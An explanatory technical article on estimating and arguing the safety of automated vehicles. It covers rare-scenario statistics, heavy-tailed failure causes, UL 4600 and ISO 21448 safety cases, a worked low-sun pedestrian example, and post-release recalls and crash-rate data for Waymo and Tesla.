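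When the imaginary type is much rarer than all the others, this is equivalent to the stopping rule for test driving. The number of recordings needed for 99 per cent confidence is then 4.6 divided by the type's probability, or about 46,000 for one in 10,000 and 460,000 for one in 100,000. The published figure of 513,000 therefore appears to be about a tenth too high. Hauer and colleagues invented three of their four distributions, including this one, so the example illustrates the method but provides no evidence about real traffic.

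*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to real recordings from highD, a public set of vehicle movements that drones filmed above German motorways. A neural network sorted three-second clips into 64, 128 or 253 categories, and the researchers calculated how many clips they would need for 95 per cent confidence that no category was missing.

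| Frequency of the missing category | 64 categories | 128 categories | 253 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

The researchers had 9,841 training clips. By the standard in the first row, that is more than enough for 64 categories but only a third of the number needed for 128. The number needed probably jumps because of very small categories. A category with a single clip has an estimated frequency of about one in 10,000, and it takes roughly 30,000 clips to be 95 per cent sure of seeing it again. Hauer and colleagues' finding that the number of types makes little difference holds only when the imaginary type is much rarer than every known one, as in the last row.

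Roßberg and colleagues acknowledge that they have no reliable way to choose the number of categories. They also balanced the data so that left lane changes, right lane changes and staying in lane were about equally common. A frequency of one in 1,000 therefore refers to this balanced collection, not to motorway traffic. The categories describe only how vehicles move, so even a complete set would not show whether the recordings included a low sun.

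Another weakness is that the coupon-collector result applies to one missing type at a time. Suppose a thousand undiscovered types each have a probability of one in 100,000. Each is too rare to violate the claim about types at one in 10,000, but together they make up 1 per cent of all scenarios. In 50,000 recordings, about 390 of these types would turn up, about 300 of them exactly once. The Good–Turing formula would then give a 300 in 50,000, or 0.6 per cent, chance that the next scenario is of a new type. This is correct, because the 610 types still missing have a combined probability of 0.6 per cent. Good–Turing is therefore the better method for engineers who want to limit the total risk from missing types.

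### When rare surprises form a heavy tail

Even a good estimate of the risk from unlisted conditions does not reduce that risk. Developers usually reduce it by driving, finding failures and fixing them. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) argues that this may achieve very little if a great many rare causes together account for much of the total. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed.

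Koopman compares two hypothetical cars that each encounter an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average. One car has 100 possible surprises and the other has 100,000. Both drive a billion test miles, and engineers then fix every surprise that occurred. The Good–Turing figures in the table follow from Koopman's numbers.

| | 100 possible surprises | 100,000 possible surprises |
|---|---|---|
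| Average distance between repeats of one surprise | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test, including repeats | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds that occur exactly once | Almost none | About 990 |
| Good–Turing chance that the next surprise is new | Almost zero | 99% |
| Average distance between surprises after the fixes | Almost no surprises left | 1.01 million miles |

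In the car with 100,000 possible surprises, fixing nearly a thousand of them increases the average distance between surprises by 1 per cent. Halving the rate this way would take about 69 billion miles of driving. Because an assessor cannot tell the two cars apart by their failure rate before the fixes, they should ask for the number of surprises that occurred only once as well as the total.

Koopman's figures show what would happen if the tail were heavy, but they aren't evidence that real roads have a heavy tail. A slide in the same talk has a question mark after the words "Heavy Tail Distribution". In the more recent *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman expects a heavy tail because ordinary things can combine in a huge number of ways. For example, if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, a car should stop, wait for the pedestrian to let go and cross,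 and then drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow".

The argument's main weakness is its assumption that each fix removes only one surprise. Adding a second sensor that works when facing the sun could prevent thousands of different misses in glare. If the 100,000 surprises belonged to 100 families, and one remedy fixed each family, the second car would be as easy to fix as the first. Koopman accepted part of this in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), writing that generalising from road data to classes of unusual situations will help. But Koopman also warns that retraining may fail to remove even the error it was meant to fix.

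After fixing a failure, developers can measure whether the fix covers many surprises by testing the car on similar scenes that they did not use for the fix. Without such evidence, a long list of corrected failures is a poor argument for release. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), Koopman and Wagner add that if unknown hazardous scenarios have a heavy-tailed distribution, a company may be unable to afford to discover enough of them for high confidence, even if all its evidence on known hazards is favourable.

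A heavy tail does not necessarily make a car unsafe, since the total rate may still be low, but it strengthens the case for measures that work without knowledge of the cause, such as lower speeds. Koopman notes that companies already use remote assistants, people who help the car when its confidence is low. This works only if the car detects that it needs help, and machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

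### Why 99 per cent coverage does not mean 1 per cent risk

Companies often report how much of the operational design domain their scenarios cover. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) defines four such measures and applies them to more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, taken from the highD recordings.

One measure of coverage uses tags, which are labels for details such as "truck" or "vehicle on the left". The researchers paired each of 18 tags with each of the ten categories, making 180 pairs, and set a required number of examples for each pair. Every pair had at least ten examples, so coverage was 100 per cent when ten were required. If 100 were required, some pairs would fall short. For example, only 13 merges into an occupied lane also involved another vehicle moving to the left, so that pair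 would be 13 per cent covered.

The other measures are for checking whether the scenarios account for everything in the recordings. The scenarios covered about 75 per cent of the recorded time, because in the rest no other vehicle was doing anything that matched a category. Of the two remaining measures, one counts the nearby vehicles that play a main part in some scenario at any point, and the other counts those that do so the whole time they are near.

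These measures help find gaps in the data, but a high score is easy to obtain. Adding the category "no vehicle ahead" would raise the time-based score from 75 to 100 per cent. De Gelder and colleagues point out that replacing all the categories with "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere" would do the same. None of the 18 tags concerns weather or light, so the perfect tag-based score would be the same if the drones had never filmed in low sun.

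Suppose a company has identified 1,000 scenario types and tested its car in 990 of them. Its coverage is 99 per cent, but this does not limit the risk to 1 per cent, for three reasons:

- The ten untested types may be common. If they make up 5 per cent of driving situations and the car fails in all of them, it fails in 5 per cent of situations.
- The car can still fail in the types it was tested in. A detector that often misses pedestrians in glare can still pass a single test.
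- The list of 1,000 may be incomplete, and types that nobody has listed do not lower the score.

The company could improve the measure by weighting each scenario type by how often it occurs. But if a car meets 30 scenarios an hour and 1 per cent of them are of untested types, it meets an untested type about once every three hours. To stay below 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, it would have to fail in fewer than one in 3,000 of these encounters, and coverage provides no evidence that it does.

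### New software and new cities

Data on unknown conditions comes from one version of the software in one set of places. A software update affects this data differently than a move to a new city does.

Updating the detector does not change road conditions, so counts of scenario types and of pedestrians in front of a low sun remain valid. The logged perception failures, however, came from the old detector, and retraining may remove some causes of failure and create others. The company can replay old recordings through the new version, but it needs a random sample of all its driving, because a collection of past failures would not include scenes that the old version handled well and the new one gets wrong.

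Moving to a new city changes how often each condition occurs, even though the software stays the same. Hauer and colleagues warn that a company that keeps collecting data in flat country is unlikely to discover mountain scenarios. They also note that bicycles often have their own lanes in European city centres, while in India they mostly share the road with cars.

Engineers can sometimes use the failure rate in the old city to bound the rate in the new one. If no condition is more than three times as common in the new city, the failure rate there is at most three times the old rate. The conditions must be described in enough detail that the car is equally likely to fail under each one in both cities. "Pedestrian crossing", for example, is too broad if people in the new city wear different clothes or cross in different places. The bound also fails if the new city has a condition that the old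 one lacked, because any multiple of the old frequency is still zero. The National Academies describe limiting such changes in advance as an unsolved problem, and warn that small changes to a model or its surroundings can have very large effects.

A car can encounter new conditions even when it is stationary. De Gelder and colleagues distinguish the operational design domain from the conditions a car actually encounters, but leave how well one covers the other to future research.

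### What random driving can and cannot show

The best argument for a numerical estimate is that it does not require a list of causes. If a company counts every dangerous event in a random sample of the hours its cars will drive, the count includes events from both listed and unlisted causes. A heavy tail does not change this. In Koopman's example, each car has about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles, which is enough to estimate its total rate to within about 6 per cent, however many causes there are.

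Calculating risk one condition at a time saves driving only if a company accepts weaker evidence than random driving, such as expert judgement, about the conditions it has not listed. Suppose the company reserves half of its limit of 10⁻⁴ dangerous events per hour for unlisted conditions. To show by random driving, at 95 per cent confidence, that they cause no more than 5 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous events per hour, it needs about 60,000 hours without an event from an unlisted cause. Testing the whole limit directly takes only 30,000 hours without any event. Testing single conditions is still useful because it shows which road users are in danger and what needs fixing.

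The best argument against relying on the number is that the sample must come from the conditions in which the cars will later drive, which nobody can sample in advance. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, warns that a car's error can be arbitrarily large if it later spends much of its time in conditions that its training data covered poorly. Road tests have the same problem, and a larger sample does not solve it. Thirty million hours on last year's streets give a very precise estimate of the risk on those streets, but the estimate may not hold if conditions change.

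This objection shows that the bound is not a permanent property of the car, but it is still credible for unchanged software on the same streets over the next few months, since most conditions there change slowly. It becomes less credible with each software update, new city and passing year, and engineers have to judge how quickly. For example, recordings made before rental scooters reached a city could not have shown how often a detector would miss their riders.

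## Writing and assessing the safety case under UL 4600

A company's safety case should include its judgement of how quickly a road test goes out of date, alongside its measurements and calculated bounds, so that somebody outside the development team can challenge that judgement. UL 4600 is a standard for writing and examining safety cases, and Koopman, its lead technical contributor, says "We're standardizing the safety case" in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

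### How UL 4600 works

UL 4600 grew out of a UL event in April 2018, a month after the Tempe crash. UL published the first edition in April 2020 and the current third edition on 17 March 2023 (UL, 2023). The standard applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision, now including trucks, so a developer cannot count an attentive driver as a safety measure. It also excludes road tests of prototypes to the extent that their safety depends on a person, so it would not have covered Uber's reliance on its operator in Tempe.

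Each clause of UL 4600 states a requirement, followed by a list of "prompt elements", which are topics the safety case should address. UL grades them as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended, and lists pitfalls separately. The prompts range from lightning striking a moving vehicle to black tyre treads on fresh black asphalt. Koopman describes the list as "Did you think of that?" questions, and says developers need to work only on those that matter for their vehicle. UL calls its requirements necessary but possibly not sufficient, and expects design teams to add their own topics.

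UL 4600 leaves the methods and numbers largely to the developer. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, the standard sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. It also prescribes no technology, so a company may omit lidar if it can argue that the car is acceptably safe without it.

The voting draft of UL 4600 (UL, 2019), which is almost identical to the first edition, includes sections on sensing, perception and machine learning. A developer who claims that perception works acceptably must report at least the rates of missed and false detections. The current edition also covers the effects of incomplete or biased training data and of inaccurate simulation models.

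Koopman and Widen report that UL 4600 highly recommends adding up the risks of the whole vehicle, whereas ISO 26262 does not explicitly require this. UL 4600 also counts damage to property and the environment as losses. A separate chapter on metrics requires safety performance indicators, measurements that show a company when a claim in its safety case has become doubtful.

A developer can narrow the operational design domain to avoid a difficult condition, but must then argue that the exclusion creates no unacceptable risk. UL gives the example of a vehicle whose domain excludes snow. Snow may still start during a trip, so the safety case has to show that the vehicle can stop in its lane and that such stops will be rare enough to be acceptable. A company that excludes low sun would have to explain what its car does when it turns a corner and faces the sun.

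### The same failures under different names

The terms "functional insufficiency" and "triggering condition" do not appear in UL's scope statement for the third edition or in the core definitions that Koopman and Widen summarise from the standard. UL describes the same failures by their sources: sensor data that may be inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, and training data that may be incorrect, incomplete or biased. In the low-sun example, glare made the camera's data misleading, and the training data may have contained too few pedestrians photographed against the sun.

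Koopman and Widen write that UL intended its terms to be compatible with those of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. A developer can also use work done under either ISO standard in the safety case, so ISO's terms may appear there.

The difference in wording is useful in practice because a UL 4600 safety case has to address a missed pedestrian whether the ISO standards would class the miss as a fault or an insufficiency. Engineers still need to find the cause to choose a remedy, but they must include the miss in the argument even if they disagree about how to classify it.

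### What each standard requires

ISO 21448 guides the analysis of one kind of weakness, while UL 4600 covers the argument for the whole vehicle. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by a principal contributor, describes UL 4600 as a framework into which other standards fit. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) likewise presents UL 4600 as a complement to the ISO standards, which it describes as insufficient on their own for Level 3 automation and above.

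| | ISO 21448 | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|
| What it classifies | Weaknesses, by whether they lie in the specification or in performance; scenarios, by whether they are known and hazardous | Topics for the safety case, by how strongly it requires them |
| What is mandatory | Meeting the objectives of each clause | A safety case, safety performance indicators and an independent assessment |
| Who assesses | The developer evaluates the residual risk; approval rules may add an auditor | The developer's own experts, then an independent assessor |
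| What counts as done | The residual risk meets the acceptance criteria | The assessor signs off, and the developer keeps the case valid during use |

The independent assessor may be an employee of the developer, although Koopman encourages companies to use an outside firm. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that this assessor mainly checks whether the case is complete and traceable, while experts within the development team assess its technical substance. The assessor's report states how far the case conforms to the standard but does not reveal the case's contents. The company receives no special certificate and need not announce the result, so the public may never learn of the assessment.

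The standards also treat release differently. Koopman and Widen explain that ISO 21448 allows for improvement after release but presumes that the developer has removed unreasonable risk by then. UL 4600 accepts that the developer may expect to have removed it and still be substantially uncertain. UL 4600's position is more realistic for a detector whose rare failures may have thousands of different causes, but it makes monitoring after release part of the argument for releasing the car.

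### How regulators use the standards

UL 4600 is voluntary, and European approval rules refer to ISO 21448. UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping requires auditors to be competent in ISO 21448 and also sets its own perception requirements. The system must have a minimum field of view and detect conditions that shorten its range, which could include glare. The organisation that tests the vehicle chooses and varies the details of the test scenarios. Putze and colleagues report that Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot was approved for German roads in 2022 and, according to its maker, meets the regulation.

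Germany's ordinance on autonomous driving goes further by accepting compliance with ISO 21448 as state of the art. But that standard allows companies to evaluate risk qualitatively, so German approval does not by itself show that anyone has calculated a failure rate.

China has its own mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, which takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems, apart from automated parking. According to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), the system must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human and must not pose unreasonable risks to its users or other road users.

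Compliance with the Chinese standard involves an assessment of the manufacturer's ability to manage safety, a review of its safety documents and confirmatory tests by a third party. IGARR's *China* (2026), which described the standard before its final approval, lists safety case assessment among the methods. A Chinese manufacturer will therefore need the kind of argument UL 4600 describes. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) reports that a national committee opened six further drafts on AI in vehicles for comment in November 2026, including one on testing driving systems built end to end from neural networks.

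Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which is still in draft. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. Neither aim sets a numerical threshold, so the final principles will have to explain how to tell whether a vehicle meets them.

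### Whether an average risk figure is enough

The British Act's two aims can conflict, because roads can become safer on average while a car drives worse than a careful person in some situations. Koopman and Widen illustrate this with a hypothetical system that halves total road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. Suppose there are 1,000 deaths a year, including 150 pedestrians. With the system, there would be 500 deaths, including 300 pedestrians. Pedestrians would bear more risk so that other people could be safer.

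Other cases involve no injury, so they do not appear in average injury rates. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work, for example by stopping in its way. Nobody has definitively shown that any of these harmed a person, but such incidents could delay a rescue. Eleven occurred around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district, which suggests that the risk is unequally distributed.

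Koopman and Widen therefore propose defining safety as meeting a set of constraints. A limit on total risk would usually be one of them, alongside limits on the risk to particular groups and rules such as stopping fully at stop signs. They also want "risk" to include patterns of losses, so that a series of minor incidents in one district could matter more than each does separately. In a companion paper, *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), they add that it is hard even to find a comparable group of human drivers for a "safer than a human" claim.

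American enforcement already works partly this way. NHTSA looks for a defect it can link to a pattern of losses, and it has not historically weighed a vehicle's overall benefit against such a defect. A company with an excellent average safety record could still face a recall if its vehicles repeatedly hit pedestrians in low sun.

Supporters of quantitative criteria can reply that these examples are a reason to use several numbers instead of one. The hypothetical system would fail a separate limit on pedestrian deaths. Putze and colleagues argue that even partial quantification makes a safety case much more rigorous. Koopman and Widen themselves warn that companies have a strong incentive to interpret definitions in whatever way makes compliance cheapest. A vague word such as "unreasonable" makes this easier than a numerical limit does.

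The reply is convincing where enough data exist, but limits for small groups quickly become impossible to test. A company would need three billion hours of driving without killing an emergency worker to show, by driving alone, that its car kills them less than once in a billion hours. A car must also stop at stop signs regardless of how many collisions this prevents. A company should set numerical limits for large groups such as pedestrians and use fixed rules of behaviour for cases it cannot measure.

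### A safety case for pedestrians in low sun

Suppose the company in the low-sun example has retrained its detector and now makes the car slow to 30 km/h whenever it heads towards a sun less than 15 degrees above the horizon. The car calculates the sun's position from the time, its location and its heading. The National Academies point out that a car that uses learned perception to check whether it is within its operational design domain can get that wrong too. Calculating the sun's position avoids this problem.

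The lower speed gives the detector more time. If a pedestrian is 40 metres ahead and the brakes take half a second to respond, a car travelling at 50 km/h can detect her up to 1.5 seconds late and still stop. At 30 km/h it can detect her up to 3.7 seconds late.

The top claim of this part of the safety case is that, on the city streets where it operates, the car does not expose pedestrians to unreasonable risk when a low sun is behind them. Five claims support it. The encounter and failure figures are the invented ones from the earlier calculation.

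| Supporting claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency: the car meets such a pedestrian at most 0.0092 times per hour | 25 encounters in 4,000 hours of recordings | Bounded, if the recordings are complete and represent the streets and seasons of use |
| Braking: the car fails to brake in time in at most 1% of encounters | 368 staged encounters at 30 km/h without a failure | Bounded, if the encounters are independent and resemble real ones |
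| Version: every released car runs the software that the team tested | A digital fingerprint of the software, read from each car and compared with the tested copy | Measured |
| Slowing: driving at 30 km/h does not create an unacceptable new danger | Supervised drives and a review by traffic engineers | Judged |
| Limit: 10⁻⁴ failures to brake per hour is acceptable | Accident statistics and a decision by the company's safety board | Judged |

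The product of the first two bounds is 9.2 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, just below the limit. This combined bound holds with at least 95 per cent confidence if the assumptions are true. The top claim is still a judgement, because it also depends on the slowing and limit claims.

The team tested the whole car, so the braking claim applies directly to the vehicle's behaviour. A company that tests only the detector needs a further argument linking missed detections to failures to brake. Salay and colleagues found that earlier safety cases for learned components lacked this link, and they provide a template for it.

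### How an assessor would attack the case

An assessor could start with the limit, since the rest of the calculation depends on it. A hundred cars driving ten hours a day cover 365,000 hours a year. At the limit of 9.2 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, they could fail to brake for a pedestrian about 34 times a year. The tests do not show that this will happen, but they do not rule it out, and no responsible safety board should accept that risk.

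If the company lowered the limit a hundredfold, to 10⁻⁶ per hour, it would need about 34,000 staged encounters without a failure. Few companies could stage that many, so this one would probably have to add a second sensor and support a new claim that the two sensors rarely fail together.

The 368 encounters may also provide less evidence than they seem to. Suppose 30 volunteers each crossed the road about 12 times, and the result depended mainly on the volunteer's height and clothing. The effective sample size would then be closer to 30 than to 368. Thirty successes support an upper bound of about 12 per cent on the failure rate, which raises the hourly bound to roughly 10⁻³ failures per hour, ten times the limit. The assessor should ask for the number of different people, coats, streets and evenings as well as the number of crossings.

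A common defect is a test set chosen by the team that trained the detector. If the team stages the encounters on the street where it collected its training images, the detector may have learned to rely on something in the background. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow behind the animal as critical evidence for a bear. The volunteers may also wear clothes that the training data covered well. Koopman and Widen warn that a detector trained on too few people in yellow might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person. A separate group should choose the streets, clothing and hours, and withhold the recordings from the training team.

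Repeated use of the same test is harder to notice. Suppose the team trained ten versions of the detector, each with a true failure rate of 1 per cent of encounters. Each version has a 2.5 per cent chance of completing 368 encounters without a failure, but the chance that at least one of the ten will pass is 22 per cent if the results are independent. If the safety case reports only the version that passed, the stated confidence is wrong. The assessor should ask how many versions took the test and what happened to the others.

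The definition of a missed detection can also change the result. *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects* (Hoss, 2023) lists the choices that affect the number of misses, including labelling rules, the treatment of hidden objects, the area that matters for safety and the criteria for matching a detection to a real object. A team that leaves out pedestrians half hidden by parked cars will report fewer misses with the same detector. The staged test counts failures to brake, which are easier to define, but the frequency claim still depends on which people in the recordings were counted as pedestrians "in front of a low sun".

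Finally, the assessor could look for cases outside the wording of the claims. A low sun behind the car can reflect off a glass building ahead and dazzle the camera just as badly. The car would not slow down, because it calculates only the sun's position. The 25 encounters in the recordings would include none caused by reflections. The company would have to extend the claims to cover reflections or treat them as a separate condition.

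Raising these objections requires technical knowledge of testing and neural networks. An assessor who checks only that every claim has some evidence could approve the case without noticing that 30 people produced all 368 results. The developer's own experts might notice, but they may have designed the test. UL 4600's division of work therefore protects well against missing topics but less well against weak evidence, unless the independent assessor also examines the technical substance.

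### Attaching an indicator to a claim

Even a sound safety case can become wrong after release, for example because people start wearing different clothes. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains how UL 4600 deals with this. Each safety performance indicator is tied to a particular claim and compares a measured value with a threshold. If the value crosses the threshold, the company must treat the claim as false and investigate.

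For the braking claim, the company could measure how often the car takes more than one second to detect a pedestrian in front of a low sun. Engineers would trace the recording of each encounter back from the first detection to the moment the pedestrian became visible. Suppose the car was this late in four of the 368 staged encounters, or 1.1 per cent. The company could then set the threshold at 3 per cent of the latest 300 encounters on the road, so that ten late detections would trigger an investigation.

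If the true share stays at 1.1 per cent, a block of 300 encounters has about one chance in 500 of triggering a false alarm. If the share rises to 5 per cent, the block has about a 93 per cent chance of triggering an investigation. A hundred cars driving ten hours a day would take about seven weeks to collect 300 encounters at the rate in the recordings.

Late detection is a leading indicator because it can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. The number of pedestrians hit is a lagging indicator, which reveals a problem only afterwards. UL 4600 does not allow a company to rely on lagging indicators alone. It also highly recommends comparing the two kinds, so the company can correct a leading indicator that predicts losses badly.

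An indicator can stay below its threshold even when the claim is false. In this example, the count relies on tracing back from the first detection of each pedestrian, so it would leave out the worst misses, the pedestrians whom the car never detects. The company would need another source for these, such as a second sensor or a review of randomly selected recordings. Ratiu and colleagues acknowledge that an indicator can miss violations of its claim, and that a large safety case has too many claims for each to have an indicator.

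Assumptions can have indicators too. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) suggests measuring how often a situation occurs after release, which would test the figure of 0.0092 encounters per hour. The company would have to compare whole years or adjust for the season, since low sun during the evening rush hour is more common at some times of year.

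Ratiu and colleagues also propose indicators that monitor the other indicators. One registers any loss that occurs without an earlier warning from the lower levels of the safety case. Another registers a new violation that occurs before engineers have finished analysing the last one. This shows that the engineers cannot keep up, and the company then needs an immediate measure, such as a lower speed limit, a smaller operating area or, in an extreme case, taking the fleet off the road. They developed this scheme from the text of UL 4600 and have not tested it on a fleet.

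## Checking the risk estimate after release

When a safety performance indicator crosses its threshold, or a company receives a crash report or a passenger's complaint, the company must decide whether its cars may keep driving while engineers look for the cause. Clause 13 of ISO 21448 covers this decision.

### What Clause 13 asks for

The clause applies to what ISO calls the operation phase, which starts once end users can activate the function. The company sets up a monitoring process before release and keeps it running while the cars are in use. The company looks for hazards, insufficiencies and triggering conditions that its earlier analysis missed, and for changes that undermine its assumptions, such as a new kind of vehicle, a new traffic rule or a new form of misuse.

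The company evaluates a new finding much as it would have before release. Engineers identify the condition and the weakness, estimate how often the two could lead to harm, and check whether the residual risk still meets the acceptance criterion. If it does not, the company must restrict the function, change it, or both. A restriction is usually quicker because engineers can impose it before they know the cause. In the low-sun example, the company could start keeping its cars off west-facing streets before sunset that same day, whereas a retrained detector would need weeks of testing.

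Companies seldom publish these evaluations, but recall and investigation documents from NHTSA show parts of them.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, restricted freeway driving twice in the spring of 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed, its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. A Waymo safety committee began reviewing the events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a lane into an active construction zone. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day.

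On 8 June, Waymo decided to recall all 3,871 of its vehicles capable of driverless freeway travel. The remedy was a software update. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June, and every car had the update by 29 June.

The triggering condition is clear, but it is unclear which insufficiency was involved. Waymo wrote that the cars gave the wrong priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Wrong priorities would be a weakness in planning or in its specification, while failed recognition would be a weakness in perception. Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank. The remedy does not show whether one or both weaknesses were responsible, since it improves recognition, changes the priorities and makes the car slow down when it detects a possible construction zone.

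The problem continued after the update. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that in November Waymo announced one recall over closed freeway lanes and another over intersections where a person directs traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, the whole driverless fleet. Days earlier, California had barred Waymo's cars from its freeways. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that the state cited three cars that had entered construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions. Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem and was still developing a remedy.

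Koopman's argument about heavy tails depends on whether one fix removes a single surprise or a group of related ones. Here, measures prompted by missed ramp signs did not prevent cars from driving between cones, and software meant to handle construction zones did not cover some closed lanes. This supports Koopman's pessimism, at least for road closures.

### Glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla concerns conditions much like the low sun. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes using only cameras, and the driver must watch the road. NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after finding four crashes in reduced visibility in the crash reports that companies must file. By March 2026 it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026).

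The conditions were glare and airborne obscurants such as fog or dust. NHTSA suspects a defect in the software that is supposed to detect when the cameras are working poorly and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. As in the Tempe crash, separate insufficiencies affected the driving and the safeguard that should have prompted the human to take over.

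Tesla began work on an update to the warning software in June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. Tesla concluded from its analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA has since upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall. The investigation covers 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

The public record does not show whether the cameras, the neural network or the specification of the warning was at fault. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla how far away the system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, and which conditions it cannot recognise. The answers would help to separate the possible causes. The agency also asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode. Nine crashes are evidence of a triggering condition, but calculating a crash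 rate also requires the mileage.

### School buses and flooded roads

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports of another condition prompted an investigation. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus, then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The cars probably detected the bus, since they reacted to it, but they may have misread the lights or the arm. The failure could therefore lie in perception or in planning. The NTSB is investigating and has not determined the cause.

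The remedy was again new software, which Waymo said every car had by 17 November 2025. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* explains that NHTSA opened a query a year later into whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after that date. The later incidents suggest that the condition still triggers failures. They do not show that the update made the cars worse, since the fleet may have driven more and people were now looking for the problem.

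NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a weakness that arises after detection. On faster roads, a Waymo car that detects a possibly impassable flooded lane may slow but not stop. NHTSA notes that Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while it developed a full remedy. Clause 13 allows for this kind of restriction.

### Crash rates over 271 million miles

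Recalls show which conditions cause problems but not how safe the cars are overall. The largest dataset on overall safety comes from Waymo, whose cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

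| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| An injury in a pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85% to 97% |

Most of the counts can be derived from Waymo's published reductions. The intervals are Poisson limits on Waymo's counts, calculated as if the human rate were known exactly, so they are slightly too narrow. They also don't account for errors in matching the two groups.

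The estimate for all injuries is precise because it rests on 183 crashes. The estimate for serious injuries rests on only three, so the rate could be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles, though even the upper end is far below the human rate of 0.21. For deaths alone, Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to detect a difference. At the national rate in the RAND study, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths over this distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 5 per cent chance of causing none, so even a record with no deaths would be borderline evidence that the fleet is safer.

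These are the company's own calculations, though anyone can repeat them from crash reports that federal rules require. In an independent study, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports for 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. Their employer, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), summarises the results in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers. Chance variation in a count of 64 gives an interval of roughly 59 to 75 per cent for that reduction. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix and 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4 per cent higher than for humans.

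### What a fleet's crash rate does not measure

A crash rate depends on the whole vehicle and the traffic around it, so it combines the detector's errors with the effects of planning, braking, remote assistance and the behaviour of everyone nearby. Seven crashes with injured pedestrians are not enough to estimate how often the detector missed a pedestrian, because nobody has published how many pedestrians the cars encountered or how many misses caused no harm.

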